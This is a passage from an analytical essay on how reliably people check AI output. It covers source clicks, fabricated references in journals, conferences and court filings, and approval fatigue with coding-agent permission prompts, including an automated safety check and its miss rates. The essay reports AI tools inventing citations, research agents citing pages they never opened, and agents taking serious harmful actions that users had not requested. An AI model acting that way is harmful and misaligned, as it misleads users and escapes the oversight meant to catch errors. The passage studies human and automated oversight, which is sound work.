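Academics have professional reasons to check sources and know how to do it. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, published logs of more than 250,000 queries to Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. One of Asta's tools answers scientific questions with reports that cite papers. Users clicked through to a cited paper's page from only about 4% to 5.5% of these reports.

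The higher figure is for reports that an AI judge rated as good, and the lower one is for reports it rated as poor. If readers were clicking to check claims, they did the least checking on the reports that needed it most. But Haddad and colleagues treat clicks as a sign of satisfaction, because people who clicked were more likely to come back. The log doesn't show whether a reader clicked because she doubted a claim or because a paper looked interesting.

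The low rate also excludes a quicker kind of check. Clicking a citation in an Asta report opens a card with excerpts from the paper, so a user can compare the claim with its source without leaving the page. Users clicked on this evidence 27% more often on their fourth query than on their first, whereas growing complacency would be expected to reduce clicks. An excerpt is weaker evidence than the full paper because the system chose it and the paper's next paragraph may qualify it.

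Logs don't record why a scholar skips a check. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers, mostly PhD students, think aloud while using AI tools on their own work for half an hour. The participants didn't know beforehand that the study was about verification.

Participants did much of their checking outside the chatbot. They pasted references into Google Scholar to see whether the papers existed, looked up authors' publication records and searched papers for particular phrases. One participant searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then dropped the word "theory" and found the passage. Others gave up on phrase searches because the chatbot had reworded the source.

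Researchers usually checked a source because the AI's answer conflicted with something they already knew. This works well for familiar material but gives little protection elsewhere, and participants often accepted summaries of papers that were new to them. Confirming that one answer was correct could also lead participants to stop checking. One participant looked up a quotation that seemed slightly off, found it accurate, and accepted the next two without checking them.

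Six participants put off verifying information until they needed it for their own writing. This is a sensible way to save time, because people never use most of what they read while exploring a topic. But it only works if they eventually check, and a half-hour session is too short to show whether they do. The fabricated references in published papers, covered in the next section, suggest that people sometimes never check.

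Six participants also noticed inaccuracies and didn't correct them. One saw that the chatbot had written "GPT-4" where the paper had used GPT-4V, a different version of the model, and said "it kind of doesn't matter". Under the first section's formula this counts as a failure of correction (*a*), although the researcher may well have been right that the mistake was harmless. Another participant opened a source page that wrongly labelled a study as a systematic review, and he discarded the study because he didn't want reviews. We can't estimate rates for these behaviours from sixteen volunteers, but they show that a count of link clicks would miss much of a scholar's checking.

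### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

The gap between 55% in the experiment and 1% on Google is smaller than it looks. Yazan and colleagues found that links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages their participants visited. Participants opened about 1.7 such pages per question, so they followed roughly two of the chatbot's links for every 100 answers, close to Google's one click per 100 visits. They ran their own searches instead, so a researcher who counted only clicks on the chatbot's links would have concluded that they hardly ever checked.

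The Google data could miss checks in the same way. About two-thirds of all searches led to another Google page or to a site that wasn't in the results, and some of those visits may have been attempts to confirm an answer. A click rate on citations is therefore better read as a minimum for *v* than as an estimate.

Even so, there are good reasons to think that the experiment shows more checking than everyday life:

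- **Recruitment.** Participants knew that an extension was logging their pages, and most people who began the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install it. Those who stayed may have been unusually cooperative.
- **Pay.** They earned £12.50 an hour, plus 10p per question as a reward for accuracy. The bonus was tiny, but five minutes of checking costs a person very little when someone else is paying for the time.
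- **Difficulty.** The questions were obscure, and participants rated their familiarity with the topics at only about 2 out of 7. Many everyday questions are easier or concern something the reader half knows.
- **Prompting.** A search button sat below every answer, and nobody could move on for the first ten seconds.
- **Exclusions.** The researchers removed people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes, along with people who gave near-identical ratings and used no sources. This is normal practice for online surveys, but it takes out some of the people who most resemble a careless reviewer.

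The recorded rate could also be too low, because participants could delete pages from the log or search in a separate window.

The Google figure also isn't a good guide to how professionals review AI output. Most people who look up an actor's age or a recipe lose almost nothing if the answer is wrong, so by the reasoning of the previous section they are right not to check. A manager who has to sign a briefing has more at stake. None of the field studies recorded whether the AI answers were correct, so they can't show how many errors readers missed by not opening the sources.

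A reader who doesn't click may still be satisfied. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges at Microsoft reviewed recordings of search sessions. They rated 53.2% of the searches without a click as successful, and 6.5% of those with a click as unsuccessful. Difficult sessions were overrepresented in the sample, so these rates don't describe ordinary searches. The judges also counted a search as successful if the user seemed to get what they wanted, which can happen with a confident wrong answer as well as a right one.

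AI systems often haven't opened the pages they cite. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models opened between 9% and 30% of the links they cited, depending on the model and the set of questions, while two Anthropic models opened fewer than 4%. They worked mostly from what the search tool returned. When a reader skips one of these links, it's quite possible that neither the reader nor the AI system has opened the page.

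## Fabricated references that passed several reviewers

A click log records whether someone opened a source, but usually not whether the answer was wrong. When a language model invents a research paper or a court ruling and the reference reaches print, we know that review failed to stop an error, even without having watched the reviewers. Anyone can expose such a reference in about a minute by searching for the title, so either nobody who handled the document looked it up, or someone did and failed to notice the problem or act on it.

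### Published papers

Maxim Topaz, a health researcher at Columbia University, began counting fabricated references after nearly publishing one. Bove (2026) recounts in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* that an AI tool Topaz used to polish a manuscript inserted an invented source without flagging it. The journal asked about the reference before publication.

His team then audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and archived in PubMed Central. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software used each reference's identifier, a code that should lead to one particular paper, to retrieve the official record and compare it with the reference as printed. The software then filtered out likely false alarms, searched four databases for the remaining references,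 and classed a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of them.

The team found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 during 2025, and to one in 277 among papers published between 1 January and 18 February 2026. Of the affected papers, 2,564 had only one or two, which looks more like carelessness than wholesale fraud. But 18 of the 30 references in one surgical paper were fake, and the team saw signs of paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts). Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

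The team estimated that 91% of the references it classed as fabricated really were. It didn't estimate how many fabricated references it missed, and according to Practical Neurology, the team excluded references without PubMed identifiers. This exclusion probably matters a great deal, because a paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead searched by title for 111 million references from PubMed Central and three archives of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Some genuine references never match a database because of typing errors or gaps in coverage. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as a baseline and counted only the later excess as fabricated. By August 2025, this excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN,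 an archive for social science, law and the humanities. They estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

Their estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is 8,140 fabricated references, twice what Topaz's team found in three years. Topaz's count is best read as a minimum. The larger estimate assumes that ordinary mismatches stayed at their old level, so it would be too high if authors had started citing more material that the databases lack. But both series rise steeply from mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues found more fabricated references in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance.

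Zhao and colleagues also come closest to measuring a catch rate. They traced 2,241 biology preprints to the versions that journals later published, and 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Peer review, editing and the authors' own revisions together had removed only about 15%. These figures exclude preprints that no journal published, some of which reviewers may have rejected because of their references. On arXiv, a preprint archive used mainly in physics, mathematics and computing, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references got past the moderators, who don't aim to check reference lists.

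### Papers at AI conferences

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, describes the best-known scan. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, ran its citation checker on 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and listed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them, about 1%. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. One reference gave its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith" and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others". A reviewer could have questioned either without looking anything up.

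GPTZero was also using the analysis to promote a new citation-checking product, as The Decoder noted in *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Anyone can look up the 100 references, so the company is unlikely to have invented its findings, but it had a reason to include doubtful cases. Ansari (2026) classified the same 100 references in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, with the help of GPTZero's notes, and judged 66 to be wholly invented. Another 27 mixed real and false details. One of these was a real paper listed with the wrong conference, two authors missing and one added, and a careless person could have made those errors without AI.

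Some of the references had a link or identifier that led to a real but different paper. Ansari lists this as the main fault in four of the 100 and as a secondary fault in 29. A reviewer who followed the link and saw a paper might have been satisfied, so a fabricated reference that passed review doesn't prove that no reviewer opened the link.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), a study by an academic team with no product to sell, found the same problem at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three major conferences on language technology. The team examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings. Software flagged 2,950 papers with references it couldn't match, and the researchers checked these by hand. They confirmed a fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). These counts are minimums, because the search concentrated on references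 that mentioned arXiv or one of the conferences, and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

Sakai and colleagues blame the workload. Reviewers must judge many papers on unfamiliar topics in a short time, and most affected papers had only one or two suspicious references in a list of about 40. Checking the list at a minute per reference would take 40 minutes and find nothing in about 97 papers out of 100. By the earlier formula, an unpaid reviewer could reasonably skip the check, especially if she assumes that the authors have read what they cite.

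### Court filings

The main count of court cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports 690 cases in the database in mid-December 2025, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) reports 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a barrister's separate tally for the UK reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

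According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. They often have no colleague to check their work, so the total is weaker evidence about professional review than its size implies. It also includes only fabrications that somebody eventually caught, whereas the journal audits mostly count ones that nobody had caught before.

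Charlotin summarises the landmark case, *Mata v. Avianca*, which ended in a sanction. Two lawyers were opposing an airline's motion to dismiss their client's injury claim. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT and filed a document citing at least six decisions that didn't exist, with invented quotations. When opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had generated those too, and they contained more false citations.

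In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them partly for defending the citations after the challenge, when they had a clear reason to check. Asking ChatGPT for copies gave them no independent evidence, because ChatGPT had made the original error, though it may have felt like checking.

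The opposing lawyers had the motive and the training to look up the cases. Journal reviewers gain very little by catching a false reference, which may help explain why so many appear in print.

### Why the counts give no checking rate

The number of fabricated references in print isn't enough to calculate what share authors and reviewers catch, because nobody records the ones an author deletes before submitting. For example, if 100 reach print, authors and reviewers could have caught 90% of the 1,000 that AI tools put into drafts, or about 9% of 110. Nobody knows how many papers and filings used AI to find references either.

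Trends are just as ambiguous. A count can rise because more people use AI, because models invent more, or because people check less, and it can fall without any improvement in checking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The fourth quarter was incomplete and cases may take time to reach the database, so the recent drop is probably smaller than it looks.

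Zhao and colleagues found that papers with more authors had fewer fabricated references. Extra co-authors may mean extra checks, but larger teams may also have more experienced members or use AI differently.

### Copied misprints before AI

Authors were skipping this kind of check long before chatbots. In the early 2000s, Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* used misprints in citations to estimate how many scientists consult the papers they cite. If several papers cite the same article with the same wrong page number, most of their authors probably copied the reference from someone else's list.

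Their main example was a famous 1973 physics paper with about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. So 151 authors had repeated an existing mistake. If the other 45 all consulted the original, the share of authors who did so is

*R ≈ distinct misprints ÷ all misprints = 45 ÷ 196 ≈ 23%*

Some of those 45 may also have copied the reference and added a new misprint. The estimate still holds if people copy wrong references as often as right ones. Each original misprint led to an average of 151 ÷ 45, or about 3.4, copies. If references in general spread the same way, 3.4 are copied for each one taken from the source. That means one in 4.4, or 23%, is taken from the source, the same estimate as before. A fuller model gives 22%, or 17% with a correction for the limited number of citations.

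In *Theory of citing* (2011), the same researchers extended the method to twelve physics papers. The estimates for single papers ranged from about 10% to 58%, and a common rate of 20% fitted all twelve.

The method assumes that an author who repeats a misprint didn't consult the original. Critics objected that someone can copy a reference and still read the paper. A physicist might also have read a famous paper years earlier and copied only the page number. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that this is probably rare, but they have no direct evidence. Their definition partly answers the objection, because they count as a "reader" anyone who consulted the original or another trusted source when compiling the references. The 20% is therefore closer to a checking rate than to the share of scientists who had ever read the paper.

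They answer other objections with data:

- **Coincidence.** Two people might make the same slip independently. The first paper put the odds at 1 in 10,000, which is far too low for one wrong digit in a four-digit page number, since there are only 36 such slips. But even odds of 1 in 50 would produce about four copies of a given misprint, not 78.
- **Repeat authors.** Some scientists repeated their own misprints in later papers. Allowing for this raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%.
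- **Database errors.** The researchers looked up 88 of the misprints in the articles themselves, and 16 of the references were correct there. They accept this as noise.
- **Fame.** Authors are more likely to meet a famous paper in other people's reference lists. For the average citation in one physics journal, the researchers put the share of readers at about 33%.

If at most a third of authors consulted the sources they cited before AI, fabricated references could have become more common recently without any decline in checking. A reference copied from another paper usually points to a real article, though perhaps to the wrong page, while one copied from a chatbot may cite an article that doesn't exist. Copying references without checking them can therefore now result in a worse error.

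### What courts, journals and conferences have changed

Courts have mostly relied on penalties and certification. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs over fictitious citations in three filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says one US state changed its court rules to require that filings include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. But signing a verification takes almost no effort, and the lawyers in *Mata* defended their citations even when directly challenged.

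NeurIPS (2026) makes authors explicitly responsible for verifying citations, and ICLR, another machine-learning conference, hired GPTZero to check future submissions, according to Goldman's (2026) *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. Topaz's team wants publishers to run automated checks before peer review and to screen papers already published.

The best evidence that systematic reference checks work comes from ACL (2026). Its reviewers spotted many non-existent references, which led to rejections, but the final checks on accepted papers found over 100 with non-existent references that several expert reviewers had missed. ACL doesn't say how many the final checks missed.

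There is little sign yet that new rules deter authors from submitting fabricated references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 in the 2025 proceedings of a major computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. No study has compared similar conferences or courts with and without the new requirements, so any effect of the rules would be hard to separate from the effects of wider AI use and better models.

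Automated checks also leave work for people. Only one in ten of the papers that Sakai and colleagues' software flagged contained a confirmed fabrication, so someone has to review the flagged papers. The software can establish that a cited paper exists, but checking whether it supports the claim takes much longer than a minute. Looking papers up is also becoming less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of non-existent papers because other papers have cited them.

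## Approving many agent actions in a row

People who work with an AI agent may have to make a small decision every few seconds, whereas peer reviewers and judges look at a document once or twice. The decisions are so frequent because the agent asks for approval before it acts, using requests called permission prompts. If a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, the agent may propose to run the test, edit a file, install a package and run the test again. Before each step, it shows her a command and waits for her to approve or refuse it.

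Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get many approval prompts gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### What a prompt lets the user check

Most approval prompts in use show only the raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative format. Sometimes that is enough, since anyone who knows the syntax can see that a command to delete a whole folder is risky. But "python3 setup.py", an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), looks routine and runs whatever code the file contains, so the user has to read the file to check the command.

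Even that may not be enough, because the danger can depend on earlier steps. An agent might have good reasons to read a customer list and to send an email, but emailing the list would do serious harm. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an action "may not be located in the action".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, so at least six reports involved both. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often users approve harmful actions.

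### Approving in advance

As the first section described, Anthropic found that users approved 97% of prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. An earlier Anthropic article put the approval rate at 93%. The rate may have risen because people became less careful, but the agent may also have improved, and users may have changed which commands triggered a prompt.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people using the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The rule often covered a general-purpose program such as Python, which can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. The 97% therefore describes only the prompts that users still saw, and the checking rate *v* must be lower for all of the agent's actions than for those prompts.

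*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust. People may also approve from habit or fatigue, or because they need to get on with their work.

Skipping the prompts can also be reasonable. Suppose reading a command properly takes 15 seconds. At the £18 an hour used earlier, that costs 7.5p, and 200 prompts take 50 minutes a day. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and the programmer would always catch it, reading them all is worth the money only when the average dangerous command does more than £750 of damage. A mistake in a practice project would cost far less than that, but deleting a company's customer database could cost far more. A blanket rule set up for the practice project is a bad idea if it still applies when the programmer starts work on the database.

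### The trial with 1,053 testers

To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

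Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check it was about to make the default. A separate AI model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, then blocks any actions it classifies as dangerous. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence what it approves.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

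| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the human tester and the automated check would stop 943 commands (89.6%), about 0.6 percentage points more than the automated check alone.

One reason is that the testers caught so few commands. If their misses had been unrelated to the check's misses, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed, and the combined catch rate would still have been only about 90.5%.

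But they caught 6 of the 116, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the check blocked. If every session were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that some commands had fewer signs of danger, so both people and the check were more likely to miss them. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so most of the 116 could be repeats of a few ambiguous ones. In that case, the overlap would mostly reflect those few commands rather than a general tendency of people and machines to miss the same things.

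A second reviewer is most useful when she notices what the first one misses, and the trial may underrate how well people do this. In its earlier article, Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the automated check had let through. Usually the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant, but a paid tester working on someone else's task has much less of this knowledge.

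### How far to trust the result

The testers had little reason to care what happened to the test environment, so their *L* in the earlier formula was close to zero. This probably made their 13.6% catch rate lower than it would have been on their own computers. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, both of which would raise the rate. It's hard to say which effect was stronger.

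Like Skitka's experiment, the trial can't show which step failed, and some testers may have recognised the danger but decided it didn't matter in a test. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. A catch rate means little without that figure, since someone who refused everything would score 100%. The earlier article does report it for the automated check, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees.

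Anthropic was also using the trial to justify a change to its product, which is a reason to look for weak comparisons. The main one is that "human review" here means people clicking through a long series of prompts. The earlier article was more cautious. It reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and called the check "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes systems. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

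The company's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the actions on a ten-point scale, and "serious" meant at least 7, which is roughly equivalent to deleting rows from a live database.

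This evidence is weaker than the trial. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions out of 1,000. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions, including all 10 harmful ones in each mode, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. On the other hand, auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping. If its sessions contained more actions, the comparison would understate its advantage per action.

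### Attention over a long session

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's block rate stayed flat.

Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since the Second World War. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how, in 1943, Norman Mackworth took up the question of why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock-like dial and respond whenever the hand made an unusual jump. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that they detected fewer signals after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

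Researchers still disagree about what declines. Some experiments found that people became worse at telling signals from non-signals. Others found that people could still tell the difference but needed to be surer before responding. Or people may sometimes stop looking. They would then report fewer real signals and raise fewer false alarms, which makes inattention hard to distinguish from caution. This is another reason to want the testers' refusal rate for safe commands.

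The comparison with permission prompts is imperfect. Mackworth's signals vanished whether or not anyone saw them, but a prompt stays on the screen until the user responds. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* notes that many vigilance experiments use boring, low-workload tasks. A programmer answering prompts, however, is usually busy with something else.

Part of the decline in Anthropic's trial could also reflect which testers reached the 50th prompt. A tester who approves everything gets through more prompts in an hour than one who reads them. Unless the vendor gave everyone the same number of prompts and placed the dangerous one at random, the group that saw it late may have included more testers who approved without reading from the start.

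### Rare targets

Other research shows that people miss things more often when they are rare, even with unlimited time to look. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

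The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of the fourteen radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, so half the scans they saw showed cancer, and they missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

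The two conditions differed in more than rarity, since the later session took place in a laboratory and the radiologists knew it was an experiment. But people presumably try at least as hard when they believe the patients are real, so lower motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic.

The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

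In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. People became much less willing to report a target, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true average effect may be smaller than the published one.

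This reluctance is often sensible. Suppose a warning sign appears in 90% of dangerous commands and 5% of safe ones. If half of all commands are dangerous, a command with the sign is dangerous about 95% of the time. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a command with the sign is dangerous only about 15% of the time, so a reviewer will be right more often by approving it. Approving it becomes a mistake when a missed danger does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening and with some commands.

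Caruso and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Users of a coding agent get similar feedback when they approve a command, nothing bad happens and the work continues. This probably reinforces their expectation that the next command will be safe too.

Reviewers may miss some bad actions because they respond too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer targets if they can correct their responses. An approved command may run immediately, so a user who notices her mistake half a second later may be unable to stop it.

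The trial can't show whether testers missed dangerous commands because they were tired or because those commands were rare, since time spent and the number of safe prompts seen rose together. Separating the two would require giving some testers breaks and others a larger share of dangerous commands. But fatigue can't be the main cause, since testers already missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in the session. Rarity could explain so many early misses only if testers arrived expecting dangerous commands to be extremely rare, perhaps after approving thousands of harmless prompts in their own work. Otherwise, many of them probably weren't reading the commands, or didn't care what happened in the test environment.

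### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this kind of job was badly designed. She wrote about people who supervise automatic control systems in factories and aircraft. Companies install such a system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it's working properly.

She gave several reasons why this fails. Citing Mackworth, she concluded that it's "humanly impossible" to keep watching for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Operators also lose the skills they need to judge the system, because they no longer do the work themselves. And if the computer makes decisions faster than they can and uses more information, they can't check in real time whether it's following its rules, only whether its decisions seem acceptable at a more general level.

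Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can record a number without noticing what it is. Similarly, it seems that people can click "approve" on a command without noticing what the command is.

Bainbridge's argument fits the difference between plans and prompts quite well. A user reviewing a plan can judge at a general level whether the agent has understood the job, but to answer a prompt she has to judge one technical step out of dozens. Even so, the 39% figure doesn't show that users would catch a dangerous plan.

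Auto mode is close to the automatic alarm she recommended. She also asked who would notice when the alarm itself wasn't working. The equivalent in the trial is the 116 commands that the check allowed, of which people noticed six. She opposed making the system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. That objection is also relevant to planted errors, which a later section covers.

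Her argument applies less directly to people who use agents for their own work. A factory operator supervised a process that engineers had designed, whereas a programmer chose the task herself and may know the code well. The programmer can also stop the agent for ten minutes to think, which nobody can do with an aircraft in flight.

### Reviewing code that agents have written

Programmers can also catch an agent's mistakes after it finishes. On GitHub, a site where many software projects keep their code, a proposed change is called a pull request, and other people can examine and discuss it before someone merges it into the project. Reviewers make a single decision about each finished piece of work, so they should tire less than they would approving a stream of prompts.

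Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review and about 23% were reviewed only by other AI agents. People visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

That looks like neglect of AI-written code in particular, but a comparison within the same projects suggests otherwise. These figures cover projects for which the researchers had pull requests from both agents and people:

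| | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Visible human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed only by people | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in pull requests about equally often whether an AI agent or a person wrote the code. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error, compared with under 2% of human comments on people's pull requests.

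These percentages don't measure how often maintainers check changes. A maintainer who reads a change carefully and merges it without comment leaves no record of having read it. Duma and colleagues also count a "thanks" as human participation, even if the maintainer wrote it without reading anything.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI help had no review or comment from anyone else. When contributors didn't own the code they were changing, about 87% of their merged changes had no human feedback, and those changes closed after an average of about four hours. By contrast, 1.3% of pull requests by AI alone closed without a comment or review from the project's contributors. Maintainers may be assuming that a person who submits AI-assisted code has already checked it.

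Review of agents' work seems to have become more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that among projects with agent-written pull requests, the share that merged all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% by February 2026. Yet in every month of the study, the median agent-written change was merged faster than the median human-written one.

Fast approval is weak evidence of carelessness, because agents may get smaller or easier jobs. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' changes are generally merged sooner but attract more comments, though both differences are negligible. When people do review AI-generated code, they may check it more carefully. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated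 code than for code written by people. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or worse code. These studies count reviews and comments, not the bugs that reviewers missed, so they don't show what share of bugs reviewers catch.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per case

In the cases so far, users could have looked more closely, but an organisation can also design a review so that nobody looks. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

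Cigna's software checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim didn't match, the software marked it for denial and a company doctor signed off on the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The software was a fairly simple matching system, not a modern AI model, but the doctors had the same role as any reviewer of automated decisions.

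Former employees said the doctors approved denials in batches without opening patient files. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that a batch of 50 took about 10 seconds. Internal records showed that one doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

The average also limits how much checking could have taken place. If reading a patient's file takes two minutes, a doctor averaging 1.2 seconds per file could have read at most one file in 100, even with no time spent on the other 99. So *v* was at most about 1%, and according to the former employees it was zero.

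The former executive who developed the system said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that requiring manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. The low rate therefore had little to do with tired or inattentive doctors. Cigna tracked how many cases each doctor cleared every month. Patients bore the cost of a wrong denial, and the company expected only 5% of them to appeal. One patient received a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin deficiency. An outside doctor overturned the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

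Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so didn't prevent anyone from receiving care.

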